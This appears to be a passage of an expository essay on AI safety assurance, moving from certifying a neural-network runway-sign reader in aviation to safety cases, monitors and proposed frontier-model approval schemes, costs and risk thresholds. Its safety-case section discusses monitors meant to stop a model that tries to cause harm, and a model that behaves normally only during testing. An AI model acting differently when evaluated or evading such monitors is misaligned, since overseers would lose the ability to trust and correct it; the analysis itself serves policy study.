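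The test result is weaker evidence than it appears. The team studied the failures, added training images and retrained until the score was high enough, the kind of repeated testing that Cima and colleagues warn about. The team later used the real frames for further training, so they can't serve as an independent test of the final network. Even a perfect score on 50 independent real images would show, with 95% confidence, only that the network fails on fewer than about 6% of such images. This may be acceptable for level D because the pilot can still see the signs.

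For level C, the aircraft brakes automatically if the pilot ignores a warning about a sign such as "do not enter". Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023), in *Runway Sign Classifier*, added a second network with a different architecture. Another person trained it, using a different programming language and images from a different simulator. A monitor passes on the first network's output only if both report the same class of sign and their boxes overlap enough:

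area of overlap / total area covered by the two boxes ≥ 0.32

Two boxes 40 pixels wide and 15 high, one shifted sideways by half its width, overlap by 300 pixels and together cover 900. Their score is 0.33, so the monitor would accept them. The team chose this loose limit to keep the system available more than 95% of the time.

The team also tagged every image with the requirements it covers, so a reviewer can quickly find requirements that few images cover. For example, only 48 of the 552 images in one set show snow.

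The team analysed 23 additional objectives for level C. It met 14 directly and covered 4 by testing the networks on an ordinary computer. For the other 5, it relied on the two-network design. These include the objectives on traceability and structural coverage, which a trained network can't meet in the usual way.

The study does not give this part of the argument enough support. The monitor detects disagreement between the two networks, so it cannot help if both miss the same sign. The team measured how closely the boxes overlapped but did not report how often both networks were wrong at the same time. When the monitor blocks an output, the pilot gets no warning, which prevents needless braking but does not prevent a missed sign.

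| Use and severity | Hazard | Evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announces signs to the pilot (minor, level D) | The pilot relies on a wrong or missing announcement | Reviewed requirements and training data, tests on simulated and real images | Few real images, no independent final test, no test of the software that reads the text |
| Warns the pilot and can brake (major, level C) | The aircraft passes a "do not enter" sign or brakes needlessly | The level D evidence, images tagged by requirement, a second network and a monitor | Mistakes that both networks share, and missed warnings when they disagree |
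| Guides an aircraft that taxis itself (hazardous or catastrophic, level B or A) | The aircraft enters a runway that another is using | No complete set yet; proposals include simulated scenarios and detection of unusual internal activity | No accepted way to trace or cover the network's structure, and no pilot to notice a mistake |

At the highest levels, a map and a separate position receiver could serve as a simple monitor. It would stop the aircraft before any runway on the map unless the aircraft had clearance, regardless of the network's output. This would cover the worst hazard if the map was current and the position accurate. It wouldn't cover a temporary sign that closes a taxiway.

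### Safety cases for general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models can't use the aviation approach directly, because they have no complete set of requirements to trace or test against. Many proposals instead rely on a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. The developer divides the main claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them.

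*Affirmative Safety* (Wasil et al., 2024) argues that developers of high-risk AI should have to show that they keep risks below limits set by a regulator. A lack of evidence of danger would not be enough. Developers could submit evidence about a model's outputs, internal activity and training, and about the company's security, safety culture and emergency plans.

Another paper from the same year, *Safety Cases* by Clymer and colleagues, describes four arguments a developer could make:

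- The model is unable to cause a catastrophe.
- Safeguards would stop it if it tried.
- It would not try, even though it could.
- Trustworthy AI advisers judge it to be safe.

The first argument is the easiest to support, since developers can test for dangerous abilities, but it stops holding as models become more capable. The second is the monitor argument described earlier, and it needs a monitor that recognises harmful actions. The third depends on behavioural evaluation and interpretability, neither of which can yet show that a harmful tendency is absent. The fourth shifts the problem to the advisers, because someone has to establish that they are trustworthy.

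For the clinic that uses a model to keep appointment records, a safety case might have five parts:

1. The hazard list includes every serious way to harm a patient.
2. The model has no access to prescriptions or payments.
3. It rarely conceals or invents records.
4. Staff notice and correct the mistakes it makes.
5. The clinic repeats the assessment when the developer changes the model.

An assessor who is 95% confident in each part should be less confident in the whole. If doubts about the parts are unrelated, the chance that all five hold is

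0.95⁵ ≈ 77%

This is easy to miss when each part has its own specialist reviewer. A developer can offset the loss with a separate argument for the same conclusion. But if both arguments assume that the model behaved normally during testing, both would fail if that assumption were false.

### Approval schemes modelled on aircraft certification

A safety case has little force unless somebody can reject it. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, argued in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that legislation moves too slowly for a technology improving at this pace. According to Turan (2026), in *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*, he wants frontier models to go through technical testing and auditing "like airplanes", under a regulator modeled on the FAA. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

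The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* summarises the framework that Anthropic published with the essay. Qualified outsiders would test for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days.

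A related bill, the FRONTIER Act, was introduced in Congress in July 2026. According to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, the bill would require the largest developers to hire independent assessors licensed by the Department of Commerce. An assessor would judge whether the developer's published safety framework, if followed, would keep catastrophic risk acceptably low. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants government reviewers to examine the most advanced models instead, because he considers private audits insufficient on their own.

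At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined five elements for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* gives the details:

- risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally;
- independent safety tests, with government power to block a model;
- outside evaluators who work inside the company with access like an employee's;
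- a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model helps to build its successor;
- safety thresholds that a company must meet before it advances its models further.

The first and third elements improve on a single inspection before release. A model can do harm while its developer is still testing it, as the incidents of 2026 showed. An evaluator inside the company can also examine training data and failed experiments that aren't visible in the finished model. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily.

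The comparison with aircraft certification holds better for the power to refuse approval than for the evidence used to decide. An FAA certifier can compare a new airplane with decades of approved designs and accident records, and the agency has published what it expects for each class of failure. Assessors of frontier models would have the same authority but would have to invent most of the standard.

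### Cost, capture and missing thresholds

Thorough assessment takes a lot of work. Sheard and colleagues estimate that the FAA spent about 100 staff-years certifying the Boeing 787. Doing as much work on a new model in two months would take 600 people. Amuse on X warns that a shortage of licensed assessors could have the same effect as a ban and favour established companies. The FRONTIER Act would limit the burden by requiring continuous outside assessment only of developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI over three years, though a smaller company could also build a dangerous model. The Act would also have a government auditor review the supply of assessors every year.

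Critics also fear regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules or the regulator to suit themselves. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, applied the term to Amodei's November plan. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) objected to an earlier White House idea for a working group of officials and industry executives, because the companies under review would help design the review. Most of the people able to evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them, and those companies also control much of the computing power that testing requires.

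The FAA delegated much of the safety review of the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, who had a conflict of interest. One of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total. Evaluators inside AI companies would need protection from a similar conflict, for instance through independent pay and the right to report directly to a regulator.

The hardest objection to answer is that nobody has agreed on the thresholds, including the one that determines which models need approval. Anthropic's framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic expects the computing power needed for a dangerous model to fall, and proposes eventually basing thresholds on what models can do.

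The other threshold is how much risk to accept. Suppose a government would tolerate one catastrophe in 1,000 years from 20 leading models together. Each model's share would be

1 / (1,000 × 20) = 5 × 10⁻⁵ per year

By the 3/p rule, one model would have to run for 60,000 years without a catastrophe to confirm this from operation alone. The British authority set its target for Concorde by working backwards from a known accident rate, but advanced AI has no comparable record. An approval would therefore have to rest on judgement about the safety case, and two competent assessors could reasonably disagree.

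*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the November proposals met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Some safety experts told Common Dreams that the plan would not stop the most dangerous advances, and Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. A ban would avoid the need to decide how much risk from such systems is acceptable, but someone would still have to test whether a particular model was too powerful to control.
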